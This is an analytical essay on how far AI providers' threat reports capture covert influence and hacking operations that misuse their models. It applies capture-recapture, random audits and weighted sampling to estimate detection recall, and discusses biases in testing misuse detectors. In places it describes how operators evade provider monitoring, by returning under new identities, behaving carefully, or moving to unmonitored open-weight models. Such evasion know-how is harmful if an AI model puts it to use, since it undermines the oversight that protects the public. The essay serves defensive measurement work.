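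Catching an operation again is evidence that an earlier ban didn't end it and that investigators could still recognise it. It is much weaker evidence of how often banned actors return, because an actor who changes enough will look new. Suppose ten banned actors come back. Four keep their old websites and habits, and the provider catches them all. The other six start afresh, and the provider catches two, records them as new operations, and misses four. Its reports would show four returns, all caught, when ten actors had returned and it had caught six. "Bogus Bylines" could be a return recorded as a new operation. OpenAI thought it looked like the work of a commercial company but couldn't identify which one, so it may have banned the same people before.

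Some actors move to another provider, like the one behind "A2Z", whom OpenAI recognised in Anthropic's March 2025 report. If Anthropic had banned the accounts without publishing the case, both companies would probably have treated the actor's activity as two unrelated operations.

### Work done with other models

Operators can also use several models at once. For the most elaborate "Stop News" videos, the operators split a script into two-sentence pieces and had ChatGPT turn each one into a prompt for a video generator. OpenAI couldn't confirm which company's generator they used. A French caption on one video had a grammatical mistake that wasn't in ChatGPT's translation. OpenAI inferred that the caption was transcribed from the audio, a step its logs didn't record.

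A Chinese case reported in February 2026 shows that one provider may see only a small part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a single ChatGPT account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025 the user asked for help with a plan to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister, who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The plan's six parts included negative comments from fake accounts, complaints to Japanese politicians from people posing as foreign residents, and posts to stir up anger about American tariffs. ChatGPT refused to help.

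At the end of the month the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The report covered five topics from the original plan, leaving out Inner Mongolia, and said the team had launched several hashtags, including one meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI found small numbers of posts with this hashtag on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv from late October, alongside memes that its models didn't appear to have made. Unrelated people would be unlikely to choose such an odd phrase at the same time, so the posts are strong evidence that the campaign was real.

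The campaign also failed. The most popular of its YouTube videos that OpenAI found had four views, and by the user's count, the platforms removed almost 200 of its accounts within days. The refusal didn't prevent the campaign, and the social media companies did more to disrupt it than OpenAI did by banning one ChatGPT account. The user still had access to ChatGPT about two weeks after the refused request. It's unclear whether anyone at OpenAI had noticed that request by then.

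The campaign against Takaichi was a small part of what the user called "cyber special operations". According to the user's reports, 300 people in one province worked on them, other provinces had similar teams, and the operations reached more than 300 foreign platforms. The teams in the user's province had also experimented with the Chinese language models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 and with YOLOv8, an image-recognition model. OpenAI couldn't confirm this.

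But some of the user's other figures were unflattering. In one update, the user reported over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or less than 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments. A report written purely to impress a superior would probably have left that out.

If the staffing figures are roughly right, OpenAI found one account belonging to an organisation with hundreds of operators, and saw mostly one person's office writing. The social media posts it traced didn't appear to come from its models, so closing the account probably made little difference to the operations. This case would still count the same in a list of disrupted operations as one in which ChatGPT had written every post.

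The models the user described are open-weight, but a model's name alone doesn't show whether anyone could have monitored its use. DeepSeek, for example, can inspect requests to its own online service but can't see what people do with a copy on a police server.

ChatGPT's logs sometimes contain evidence that users are considering switching to another model. In the October 2025 hacking case, users who were writing phishing emails with ChatGPT also researched how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek. OpenAI couldn't tell whether they had gone ahead or which model they had finally used. Operators who start with an open-weight model on their own machines leave no such evidence. If fewer cases are published in future, there may be fewer operations, or more of them may have moved to models nobody monitors.

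## Estimating recall from what is published

Late discoveries and returning actors show that providers miss some operations, but not how many. Statisticians can estimate such a number either by comparing two independently made lists of operations or by checking a random sample of accounts. Both methods need figures that providers have and outsiders don't.

### Three kinds of recall

| Recall of | What it measures | What the reports contain |
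|---|---|---|
| Operations | Operations caught, out of all that used the model | Some of the operations caught |
| Accounts | Accounts found in one operation, out of all it had on the service | The number found, in some cases |
| Operations before harm | Harmful operations stopped in time, out of all that did harm or would have | How far some operations had spread |

A provider can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose 20 harmful operations use a model, each through ten accounts. The provider catches ten operations, four of them before they do any harm, and finds six accounts in each. It could truthfully report a recall of 50% for operations, 60% for accounts within the operations it caught, or 20% for stopping harm in time.

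Account recall is the easiest for a provider to investigate, because it can start from a known operation and watch what continues after a ban. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic moved to a second pool. Anthropic had missed that pool if it already existed, but the original ban may have been complete if Alibaba's suppliers created it afterwards.

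Recall before harm is the hardest to estimate, because it requires a guess about what would have happened without the ban. Anthropic says it disrupted several influence operations before they could build an audience. The claim is fairly convincing for part of the Malaysian case. The operators registered the domain of their fake news site on 10 May 2026, and the site's YouTube channel had posted only one video.

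The argument is less convincing for LKM, the French agency. Its fake news sites had been publishing for at least eleven weeks before the ban and had still drawn little visible engagement. The sites may have been unpopular, so counting LKM as harm prevented would credit Anthropic with stopping harm that might never have happened.

### Why the number of cases isn't enough

OpenAI has studied 30 influence operations since early 2024, according to CoinGape. Catching 30 would mean 75% recall if 40 operations used its models in that time, and 10% if 300 did.

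Readers can't calculate recall from Anthropic's nine published influence cases either. Anthropic mentions no outside tip for seven of them, or 78%. If another 91 operations used Claude without anyone noticing, that share would still be 78%, but Anthropic would have found at most seven of the 100 operations by itself.

To estimate recall, a reader would need to know how many of the operations that outsiders found were already known to Anthropic. The two tips don't show this, because they cover only operations that Anthropic had not found first. If someone sends a tip about an operation that Anthropic has already banned, the case still counts as an internal find, and Anthropic may have received ten tips like that. It would therefore be just as wrong to conclude from the two tips alone that recall was zero.

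### Capture-recapture

Capture-recapture estimates the size of a population from two incomplete lists. *Capture–recapture sampling and indirect sampling* describes the classic example of fish in a lake. A researcher nets some fish, marks them, puts them back, and nets more the next day. If a fifth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish in the lake.

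For AI misuse, the first list would contain the operations found by insiders, the provider's own investigators. The second would contain those found by outsiders, such as journalists, researchers and other companies. Call the lengths of the lists n₁ and n₂, the number of operations on both lists m, and the unknown total N. If the outsiders' list is a fair sample of all operations, insiders should know about the same share of it as they do of the total:

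m / n₂ ≈ n₁ / N

Rearranging this gives

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

insider recall = n₁ / N ≈ m / n₂

The estimate of recall doesn't need n₁, so a provider could publish it without revealing how many operations it had caught.

In a hypothetical example, insiders find 20 operations, outsiders find 10, and 5 are on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 10 / 5 = 40, and insider recall is 5 / 10 = 50%. The two lists contain 25 different operations, so by this estimate neither group found the other 15.

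This estimate is rough because it depends on only ten operations. A standard 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 24% to 76%, which corresponds to a total of 26 to 84 operations. If outsiders had found 40 operations and insiders already knew 20 of them, the interval would narrow to about 35% to 65%. A useful estimate would need dozens of operations that outsiders found on their own.

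The published reports don't give m. An outsider can't work it out by comparing the reports with other people's findings, because a provider may have banned an operation without writing about it, as OpenAI had for a time with "Nine–emdash Line". To find m, someone has to check the outsiders' list against the provider's private records.

The outsiders' list must also contain only operations that used the provider's model. If 4 of the 10 operations in the example didn't use it, the provider caught 5 of the 6 it could have caught, and its recall was 83%. Outsiders often can't tell which model an operation used, so the provider would have to help with this too. But it might be least able to tell that its model was used in the operations it had missed.

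### When the two lists mislead

#### Missed matches and early bans

*Capture–Recapture, Epidemiology, and List Mismatches* (Seber, Huakau and Simmons, 2000) discusses a problem in counting people with diabetes, where wrong or mistyped details can hide the fact that the same patient is on two lists. Influence and hacking operations are even easier to mismatch, because each company chooses its own names. For example, Anthropic calls one Russian espionage actor GTG-20006, while the public reports it links to this actor use the name Midnight Blizzard.

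If researchers in the invented example missed one of the five matches, the estimated total would rise from 40 to 50 and estimated recall would fall to 40%. Treating two different operations as one would lower the estimated total and raise estimated recall.

The simple formula also assumes that the population stays the same while people make both lists. A provider that bans an operation early may remove it before outsiders have anything to find. In the fishing example, this would be like keeping the first day's catch instead of putting it back. Few marked fish would turn up in the second net, so the researcher would overestimate the number of fish in the lake. Quick, effective bans could therefore make a provider's recall look lower than it is.

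#### Careless operators

Some operations are easier for everyone to find. An operator who reuses photographs, posts the same text from hundreds of accounts and tells a chatbot where they work may alert both researchers and the provider, while a careful operator may go unnoticed by both.

In the next example, 20 careless operations and 100 careful ones use a model. Insiders find 80% of the careless operations, while outsiders find 50%. Each group finds 10% of the careful ones.

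| | All operations | Found by insiders | Found by outsiders | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 20 | 16 | 10 | 8 |
| Careful | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 120 | 26 | 20 | 9 |

Capture-recapture gives a recall of 9 / 20, or 45%, and a total of about 58 operations. True recall is 26 / 120, or 22%. The estimate is about twice the true value, even though nobody shared any information, because both lists consist largely of careless operations.

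#### Tips

Sharing information makes the problem worse. If the outsiders in the original example tell the provider about all ten operations they found, the insiders will investigate the five they had missed, and their list will grow to 25, including all ten from the outsiders. The formula then gives a total of 25 × 10 / 10 = 25 and a recall of 100%, although 15 more operations are still running undetected.

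Investigators in this field often share tips and findings. OpenAI began its 2024 investigation of the Russian operation "Stop News" after reviewing indicators in a Meta report. Counting "Stop News" as an operation that both companies found independently would inflate the estimate of OpenAI's recall. Outsiders also use providers' reports, as Code for Africa did when it investigated the fake commentator "Dr Manuel Godsin".

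Good records would largely solve this. Outsiders could send a dated list to an auditor before showing it to the provider, and the auditor could count only the matches that each side found without the other's help. Careless operators would still distort the estimate.

#### How much the assumption matters

In *Sensitivity and Uncertainty Analysis for Two-Stream Capture-Recapture in Epidemiological Surveillance*, Chen estimates the size of a population from two lists that may not be independent. The strength of the dependence can't be determined from the lists alone, so Chen assumes different values for it and calculates the population size for each.

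The same approach works for the invented example with 20, 10 and 5 operations. The unknown is how much more likely insiders are to find an operation if outsiders found it than if they missed it.

| Insiders' chance of finding an operation that outsiders also found | Estimated total | Insider recall |
|---|---|---|
| Half as high | 25 | 80% |
| The same | 40 | 50% |
| Twice as high | 70 | 29% |
| Five times as high | 160 | 13% |

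In the third row, insiders found half of the outsiders' 10 operations and therefore a quarter of the rest. The 15 operations that only insiders found are a quarter of 60, and adding the outsiders' 10 makes 70. All four rows fit the data perfectly. An estimate that shows only the second row leaves out the most important uncertainty, which is larger than the confidence interval suggests.

A third list can help. The National Academies' *General Approaches to Capture-Recapture Sampling* describes log-linear models, which allow for dependence between lists and work best with several of them. With lists from a provider, a social media company and outside researchers, an operation can appear in seven combinations, such as on the first two lists but not the third. The model uses these seven counts to estimate how many operations nobody found.

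But different models that fit the seven groups can give different estimates for the eighth. *Evaluating tools for capture-recapture model selection* (Wesson et al., 2022) notes that the best criteria for choosing between models remain uncertain. A few dozen operations spread over seven groups would also leave some nearly empty.

Operators' own records might be a better second list. In February 2026 OpenAI described a user in China whose status reports pointed to many earlier operations. OpenAI could check how many of these it had already known about. Such a list doesn't depend on what journalists easily notice, but it covers only one organisation and would be useful only for operations that had used OpenAI's models.

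### Auditing accounts at random

A provider could estimate recall without outside lists by having investigators examine a random sample of accounts, then checking how many of the abusive ones its normal systems had already flagged. If the sample contained 40 abusive accounts and the systems had flagged 10 of them, recall would be about 25%.

Abuse is so rare that an audit may find none even when many cases exist. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explain a simple rule for surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. If none of n patients has had it, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3 / n, when n is greater than 30.

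This "rule of three" comes from asking how common something could be and still have a 5% chance of not appearing in the sample. If a share p of accounts are abusive, the chance of finding none in n random accounts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3 / n.

If a provider examines 10,000 random accounts and finds no abuse, as many as 3 in 10,000 accounts could still be abusive. On a service with a billion accounts, that would be 300,000 abusive accounts, which is far more abuse than in all the published influence cases put together.

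The limit assumes that investigators recognise every abusive account they examine. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to 600,000. This is a serious problem when estimating covert operations because a meaningful share of threat activity, as OpenAI has acknowledged, could also have an innocent purpose. An investigator who checks one account at random might see only a few translated articles and some website code.

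Estimating recall also requires a very large sample. If 1,000 of a billion accounts belong to covert operations, a provider must examine about 3 million accounts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Anthropic's random sample of 250,000 US conversations in September 2026 contained about five that broke its election rules. If its systems had already flagged three of the five, estimated recall would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 23% to 88%.

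Counting accounts also gives too much weight to operations with many accounts. A randomly chosen account is 5,000 times as likely to come from a pool of 5,000 as to be LKM's only account. To estimate the number of operations, an auditor would have to count each sampled account as a fraction of an operation, such as 1/29 for an account from the Bangladeshi network. That requires knowing how many accounts each operation has. If investigators had found only 3 of the 29, they would count each as 1/3 and overstate the number of such operations almost tenfold.

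### Sampling suspicious accounts more often

The provider can audit more efficiently by checking suspicious accounts more often and correcting for this afterwards. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses this method to estimate the share of views that go to rule-breaking content.

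Pinterest gives each item a weight that determines its chance of selection:

weight = views × (risk score + ε)

The risk score comes from a classifier. The small constant ε keeps every item's chance of selection above zero, even if the classifier scores it as harmless. A language model then labels each selected item as breaking the rules or not. In the final estimate, Pinterest weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection, so an item ten times as likely to be selected counts a tenth as much.

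The method finds many more violations for the same amount of work. In three policy areas, the share of violations in Pinterest's samples was 6, 11.4 and 10.8 times as high as when it selected items by views alone.

An AI provider could use a simpler version to estimate the recall of its classifier. Take a service with a million accounts, of which the classifier has flagged 10,000. Investigators check 5,000 flagged accounts and 5,000 others. Each flagged account in the sample then stands for 2 accounts, and each unflagged one stands for 198. If investigators find 50 abusive accounts in the first group and 1 in the second, then

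abusive accounts flagged = 50 × 2 = 100

abusive accounts missed = 1 × 198 = 198

recall = 100 / (100 + 198) ≈ 34%

With 10,000 accounts chosen completely at random, investigators would have expected to find only about 3 abusive ones instead of 51.

But two-thirds of the estimated abuse now depends on one unflagged account. If investigators had not selected it, estimated recall would have been 100%. By the rule of three, up to 594 accounts could still have been missed, and recall could have been as low as 14%. Weighted sampling is very good at measuring abuse that a classifier partly recognises, but much less useful for operations that look entirely innocent, which are the most likely to be missing from the threat reports.

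Relying more heavily on the scores doesn't solve this. Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violations. Using the classifier's score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Squaring the score narrowed it by roughly another 15%, but raising it to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the unmodified score, because low-scoring violations were so unlikely to be sampled that any one that was had an enormous effect on the estimate.

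A poor classifier is less of a problem. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated scores less accurate, the confidence interval widened by up to 63%, but the estimate remained correct on average. This matters for measuring recall because the audit shouldn't depend on the classifier it is testing.

Mistakes by whoever labels the sample are more serious. If 0.1% of content breaks the rules and the labeller wrongly condemns just 0.1% of harmless items, about half of the apparent violations are false. Dobi and colleagues describe a correction:

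true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

where f is the share of harmless items that the labeller wrongly condemns and r is the share of real violations that it recognises. If the labeller recognises 90% of violations in this case, it will measure a share of about 0.19%, and the formula brings that back to 0.1%.

The correction works only if the provider knows f accurately enough. If one account in a million belongs to a covert operation, even an f of 1 in 10,000 would produce about 100 false positives for every abusive account. An AI labeller that checked 3 million accounts would then flag roughly 303, of which 3 were abusive. People could review all 303 by hand, but they would have only three abusive accounts from which to estimate recall.

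Pinterest also has an easier task, because a reviewer can usually judge an image by looking at it. An AI provider's reviewer may need to compare several accounts, search social media and read months of conversations before concluding that an account belongs to an operation. Even where the method works, the public may not see the result. For example, Pinterest keeps its actual rates for sensitive policies confidential.

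### Do most operations really have little reach?

Most of the operations that providers have caught don't seem to have reached many people. None of the five influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject rated higher than Category Two on the Breakout Scale, and Anthropic says that most of the content it found drew little or no authentic engagement. These findings apply to AI influence operations in general only if the ones providers missed are similar to the ones they caught.

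Anthropic's ratings are less uniform than its general statement suggests.

| Breakout Scale rating | Anthropic's cases, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| One | Kenya |
| Two | LKM, Malaysia, exiled Iranian opposition |
| Three | Iranian institutions, Bangladesh, campaign directed from the UAE |
| Four | Central African Republic |
| No rating given | Russian state-media writers |

The Category Three ratings are probably too high as measures of reach. Anthropic justified all three mainly by activity on several platforms, which can also fit Category Two if there is no breakout. In the Bangladesh case, it found no evidence that the videos had reached an audience beyond the channels and profiles where they appeared. The unrated Russian case probably had a large audience, because established state media published some of the text. Seven of the nine cases seem to have had limited reach, and the other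 two much more.

There are good reasons to think the missed operations had more reach than the caught ones. Some caught operations may have had little reach because Anthropic stopped them while their operators were still building them. Careful operators may also be better at avoiding detection and finding an audience. "Bogus Bylines", for example, made requests that looked ordinary and placed articles in real news outlets.

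"Dark Clark", OpenAI's highest-rated case, is even more worrying because most of the evidence came from reports that the operators wrote with ChatGPT. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told KJZZ that this shortcut helped get them caught. If they had written the reports without ChatGPT, they could have run much the same campaign and left OpenAI with far less evidence.

Finding only part of an operation can also make its reach look smaller than it was. According to CoinGape, OpenAI rated the articles from "Bogus Bylines" Category Four but the same operators' social media activity Category Two. CNA reports that the operators' comments typically received only single- or double-digit numbers of views, likes and replies. If OpenAI had found only the comments, the operation would have looked like another failure.

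On the other hand, journalists and researchers are more likely to notice an operation with a large audience. Anthropic's only Category Four case began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, which had investigated the radio station involved. If this is typical, the operations that developers miss may have less reach than the ones they catch. But one case is weak evidence of a pattern, especially since Anthropic's other credited tip led to the Kenyan operation, its only Category One case.

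The result depends on which operations are easier to catch. In both rows of this invented example, 80 operations have little reach and 20 have a lot.

| Share of low-reach operations caught | Share of high-reach operations caught | High reach among caught operations | High reach among missed operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 15% | 3 of 35 (9%) | 17 of 65 (26%) |
| 40% | 80% | 16 of 48 (33%) | 4 of 52 (8%) |

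In the first row, a reader of the reports would underestimate how often operations reach a large audience, and in the second they would overestimate it.

It may still be true that most operations have limited reach. If seven of Anthropic's nine cases had limited reach, low-reach operations would have to be at least 3.5 times as likely to enter the report as high-reach ones for them not to be the majority overall. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, which probably favoured operations with more reach, so low-reach operations would have to be more than 3.5 times as likely to be detected. That is possible, but nothing published shows a difference that large. The 3.5 figure is very uncertain because it is based on only nine cases.

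It is therefore plausible to guess that most operations have little reach, but we can infer little about the total harm from that, since one successful operation may affect more people than 50 failures. An operation's reach can also change. Ben Nimmo of OpenAI warned in 2024, as KQED reported, that operations that have failed for years can suddenly break out if nobody is looking for them.

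## Using published cases to test a detector

The gap between caught and missed operations also distorts tests of detection software. A group detector examines the actions of individual accounts and decides whether several accounts belong to one operation. Published cases provide known examples for testing such a detector, and they are good for finding bugs. But they include only operations that somebody caught, so a detector can score very well on them and still miss most operations.

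### Turning a report into labelled examples

A labelled example combines what a detector can observe with the correct verdict. Threat reports are much better at supplying verdicts than observations.

| Information | In the reports | Problem for a test |
|---|---|---|
| Social media handles and domains | Often in Anthropic's cases, less consistently in OpenAI's | Lists may be samples, and accounts vanish after a takedown |
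| Dates | Sometimes | Activity, ban and publication can be months apart |
| Behaviour | In prose, for nearly every case | Someone has to turn the prose into measurable features |
| Prompts | Paraphrases and short excerpts | Too little to train on |
| Links between accounts on the provider's service | Rarely, and in general terms | A group detector depends on them |
| Innocent look-alikes | None | Without them, nobody can measure false alarms |

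For the French LKM network, Anthropic lists a sample of the fake news sites with their matching X accounts, and says the full list is available separately. An outside researcher who finds archived copies of the articles could test whether a detector puts the sites in one group. The domains are "defanged", with extra characters that stop them working as links, so software has to restore them before matching them. The case can't be used to test a group detector on Claude itself, because the whole network used a single Claude account.

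Test prompts written to fit a report's description, such as Bengali requests for 15 headlines, 3 stories and 15 image prompts, will probably be too easy to detect. They contain the traits that investigators noticed but lack the ordinary work that surrounded those traits.

Each label should apply to an operation, with the operation's accounts listed under it. Suppose a test set contains the Bangladeshi operation, which used 29 Claude accounts, and 12 other operations that used one account each. A detector that recognises only the Bangladeshi accounts finds 29 of 41 accounts, or 71%, but 1 of 13 operations, or 8%.

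The tester also has to decide in advance what counts as catching an operation. A reasonable rule might be that a flagged group must contain at least half of the operation's known accounts, and that those accounts must make up most of the group. Without the second condition, a detector could pass by putting every account on the service into one group.

Each account needs separate labels for who ran it and what it did, because an operator's account may contain only innocent work. The lead, the strength of the link to the operation, and all three dates are also worth recording. Some published data can't support these labels. Guru and colleagues anonymised their data on 832 hacking accounts, so outsiders can't tell which accounts shared an owner.

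### Unknown is not innocent

A detector's test data can label the published operations as abuse, but everything else on the service is unlabelled, and some of it is abuse that nobody has found. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) compares this to medical records, which list diagnosed diseases. A patient with no diabetes diagnosis may still have diabetes.

Methods for this kind of data usually assume that the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives. Bekker and Davis define the chance that a positive example gets a label as

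e(x) = P(labelled | positive, x)

where x stands for the example's observable traits. Under the random-sample assumption, e(x) has the same value, c, for every positive. For threat reports, c is the provider's recall multiplied by the share of caught operations that it writes up. If c really were the same for all operations, a detector's recall on published cases would be a fair estimate of its recall on all of them.

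The assumption fails here because an operation's traits affect whether anyone finds it. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) note in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* that labelled examples may be the ones that are easier to obtain or more obviously positive. Providers also prefer to publish unusual cases. Published cases therefore overrepresent conspicuous and unusual operations.

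Suppose that 30% of all operations are of the kind that gets published. A detector catches 90% of those and 20% of the rest. Its true recall is

0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 20% = 41%

A test on published cases shows 90%, and adding more cases of the same kind only makes the wrong answer more precise.

The test also gets precision wrong, but this time the estimate is too low. Suppose there are 100 operations, and reports have covered all 30 of the familiar kind and none of the other 70. The detector flags 50 groups, of which 27 are familiar operations, 14 are unfamiliar ones and 9 are innocent. Its precision is 41 / 50, or 82%. A tester who treats every unpublished group as innocent will calculate 27 / 50, or 54%.

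If the developers improve the detector so that it finds 34 of the unfamiliar operations instead of 14, with the same 9 false alarms, true recall rises to 61% and true precision to 87%. But in the test, measured recall stays at 90% and measured precision falls to 39%, so the tester would reject the improved detector.

Weighting can help if the published cases include a few unfamiliar operations. Suppose there are 50 cases, and the detector catches 36 of the 40 familiar ones and 2 of the 10 unfamiliar ones. Its raw recall is 76%. If the true shares are 30% familiar and 70% unfamiliar, weighting by them lowers the estimate to 41%. But the tester needs a source for those shares, and the 20% recall on unfamiliar operations is based on only ten cases. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 51%, and that uncertainty alone would put overall recall between 31% and 63%.

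Bekker and colleagues found that allowing for biased labels improved their classifiers even when they didn't know exactly how the bias arose. That is encouraging for training, but weighting the published cases can't represent a kind of operation that has no published examples.

The evaluations of many algorithms for positive and unlabelled data have a related flaw. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, found that many rely on confirmed negatives to choose the algorithm's settings, which real users don't have. When they compared algorithms under common rules, none performed best on every dataset and measure, and some early, simple methods did well.

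One measure they recommend instead is the chance that a detector scores a known positive above a randomly chosen unlabelled example. This needs no confirmed negatives and no estimate of how common abuse is, but it still assumes that the known positives are typical. In the example above, the improved detector would give higher scores to unfamiliar operations in the unlabelled pool, so this measure could fall as well.

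Bans also make abuse rarer among the groups that remain. If 100 of 10,000 groups are abusive and the provider removes the 30 it knows about, the abusive share falls from 1% to about 0.7% (70 of 9,970). Wang and colleagues found that algorithms built for a sample of the full population did significantly worse on what was left after this kind of removal, unless they were adapted.

### Circular tests

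A test is circular when the detector uses the same signals that investigators used to find the cases. If investigators found 100 accounts by searching for shared payment cards, a detector that flags shared cards will find all 100. That score doesn't measure how well it detects operators who use a different card for each account.

Medical researchers know a milder version as verification bias. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) explains that patients who test positive on a new test are more likely to get the definitive test afterwards. If the new test flags 60 of 100 sick patients, and doctors check all 60 but only a tenth of the patients it cleared, they would find 4 of the 40 sick patients it missed. The test would then appear to catch 60 of 64 sick patients, or 94%, when it really catches 60%.

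*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) measured this effect in simulations of software that searches health records. Ignoring the unequal checking made the estimated share of real cases found about 13 percentage points too high. Accounting for how the reviewers had sampled the unflagged patients removed almost all of the error. Readers of threat reports can't make this correction, because they don't know whether anybody checked unflagged accounts.

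It is sensible for providers to improve their detectors using their own cases, but those cases then can't show how well the updated detectors handle anything new. Anthropic, for example, built new detections from its influence cases and, according to Guru and colleagues, updated its classifiers using what it learned from the 832 hacking accounts.

*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of changes to security detection rules, deals with the same difficulty in its own software. The study refined a program that identified one type of change, then had a person label 120 changes by hand, 60 that the program had flagged and 60 that it hadn't. The labeller saw them in shuffled order, without the programmers' explanatory notes. An AI provider could copy this design by giving its investigators both flagged and unflagged accounts to review and hiding the detector's scores from them.

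### Leakage from published indicators

Leakage occurs when a detector gets the answer from information it wouldn't have in real use. A list of known domains is the obvious source. If the detector uses a blocklist that includes LKM's sites, finding LKM only shows that the blocklist works.

Detectors built on language models are harder to check, because the model may have been trained on the threat report. It could recognise "Mia Clark" or "Ervin B. Hoskins" as a fake person without analysing any behaviour. Testers can replace the names, domains and hashtags with neutral ones and see whether the score drops. It is safer to use only cases published after the model's training data ends, provided the detector can't search the web.

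When a platform suspends an operation's accounts together, they all stop posting on the same day, and a detector may learn to identify them by that shared end date. Testers should cut off the suspended accounts' histories well before the ban and apply the same cutoff to the innocent accounts.

Testing a detector requires innocent accounts for comparison, and the best public source of them shows how difficult they are to choose. In *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations*, Seckin, Pote and colleagues (2024) started from 26 campaigns that Twitter had taken down and attributed to 16 state actors. For each campaign, they looked for other accounts that had used the same hashtags on the same dates, and they collected over 13 million posts from about 303,000 of these accounts.

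Some of the comparison accounts may belong to other operations. Seckin and colleagues give the example of a spammer promoting a cryptocurrency under a popular hashtag that an influence campaign also used. If a detector correctly flagged the spammer's accounts, the test would count each one as a false alarm.

Another difference is that the archive has the full timelines of the campaign accounts, which can span years, but at most 100 posts from a comparison account on a matching date. A detector could separate the two sets fairly well by the length of their histories, but this method would be useless on a live service.

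### Splitting by actor and date

Splitting accounts at random into training and test sets is a serious mistake when testing a detector of coordinated accounts, because accounts from the same operation may end up in both sets. The detector then only has to recognise an operation it has already seen.

Each operation should go entirely on one side of the split, along with everything else by the same actor. For example, OpenAI's three sets of accounts from the Iranian operation STORM-2035 belong together. Operations that used the same reseller or prompt templates should also stay together. Even a careful split can fail when the actor is unknown, as with "Bogus Bylines".

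Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, measured how much the split matters. They used 20 campaigns from Twitter's archive, training on 12 and holding back 8. The scores below are a version of F1, a measure that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score was the average of separate scores for abusive and innocent accounts. Half of the test accounts were abusive, so guessing would score about 0.5.

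| Detector | Same campaigns | Known actor, later period | New actor | New actor, later period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (statistics on each account's behaviour) | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| BERT (text of each account's posts) | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Fused graph (similar behaviour across accounts) | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| IOHunter (network and text) | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
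| IO-AI (Tian and Rizoiu's own) | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

On familiar campaigns, all five detectors score well, with little difference between them. On a new actor, BERT is barely better than guessing. Performance drops much less for the two detectors that compare accounts with one another, which is a good reason to judge accounts as groups. IO-AI's lead over IOHunter on new actors is small compared with the variation between training runs.

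Recent training data matters even when the actor is familiar. On 2021 data, a version of IO-AI with ordinary training scored 0.74 when its training included 2020 and 0.55 when it didn't. Leaving out 2020 lowered the full version's score from 0.86 to 0.79.

IO-AI held up better because Tian and Rizoiu trained it against simulated operators that learned to avoid detection. The ordinary version missed 43% of such operators and the full version missed 15%, at similar false-alarm rates. Simulated operators that learned only to seek engagement became easier to catch because they took up the rapid, emotional reposting typical of the archived campaigns.

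Detection improved most on operations unlike those in the training data. Accounts that Twitter linked to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, mostly wrote original posts through the ordinary website, and only 14% of their posts were retweets. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 10%, the detector caught 42% of these accounts with ordinary training and 73% with the full version.

Even 73% would be of little use on a real service at that setting. In a test where half the accounts are abusive, 73% recall and 10% false alarms give a precision of 88%. If one account in 1,000 is abusive, precision is

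0.001 × 0.73 / (0.001 × 0.73 + 0.999 × 0.10) ≈ 0.7%

The campaigns date from 2018 to 2021, before ChatGPT, so these scores can't be applied to operations that use language models. The drop in scores between familiar and new actors will probably hold up better.

Tian and Rizoiu also suggest a way to choose what to test next. They used unlabelled posting histories to measure how differently two groups of accounts behave. The more the groups differed, the worse a detector trained on one tended to work on the other, with a rank correlation of −0.58. A provider could use this measure to find the customers least like its past cases and examine those first.

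### A tight cluster isn't necessarily an operation

Many coordination detectors connect accounts that act alike and then look for densely connected groups. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) tested this approach on the 26 campaigns from Seckin and colleagues, examining seven kinds of action separately, such as reposting a post or sharing a link.

They gave each pair of accounts a p-value, the chance that independent accounts would act so close together in time, and turned it into a score of −ln p − 1. Independent pairs average zero. If the pairs in an operation of k accounts, among n accounts in total, have an average score of μ, then no test can reliably detect a fairly small operation when

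μ < √(2 ln(n / k) / (k − 1))

Among 10,000 accounts, the limit is about 1.24 for an operation of 10 accounts and 0.31 for one of 100. The larger operation can be four times as subtle and still be detectable in principle.

The theory's predictions depended heavily on the definition of coincidence. It predicted easy detection in 84% of the combinations of campaign and action under the loosest definition, which ignored daily routines and viral posts, but in 36% under a definition that allowed for many people reacting to the same viral item.

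Dense groups turned up almost everywhere, whether or not they were the operation. Under a definition that allowed for each account's daily routine, detection should in theory have been impossible in 51 combinations. A search still found a significantly dense group in 47 of them, but it identified the campaign's accounts better than chance in only 15. Finding a tight cluster is therefore not enough to show that a detector has found the campaign.

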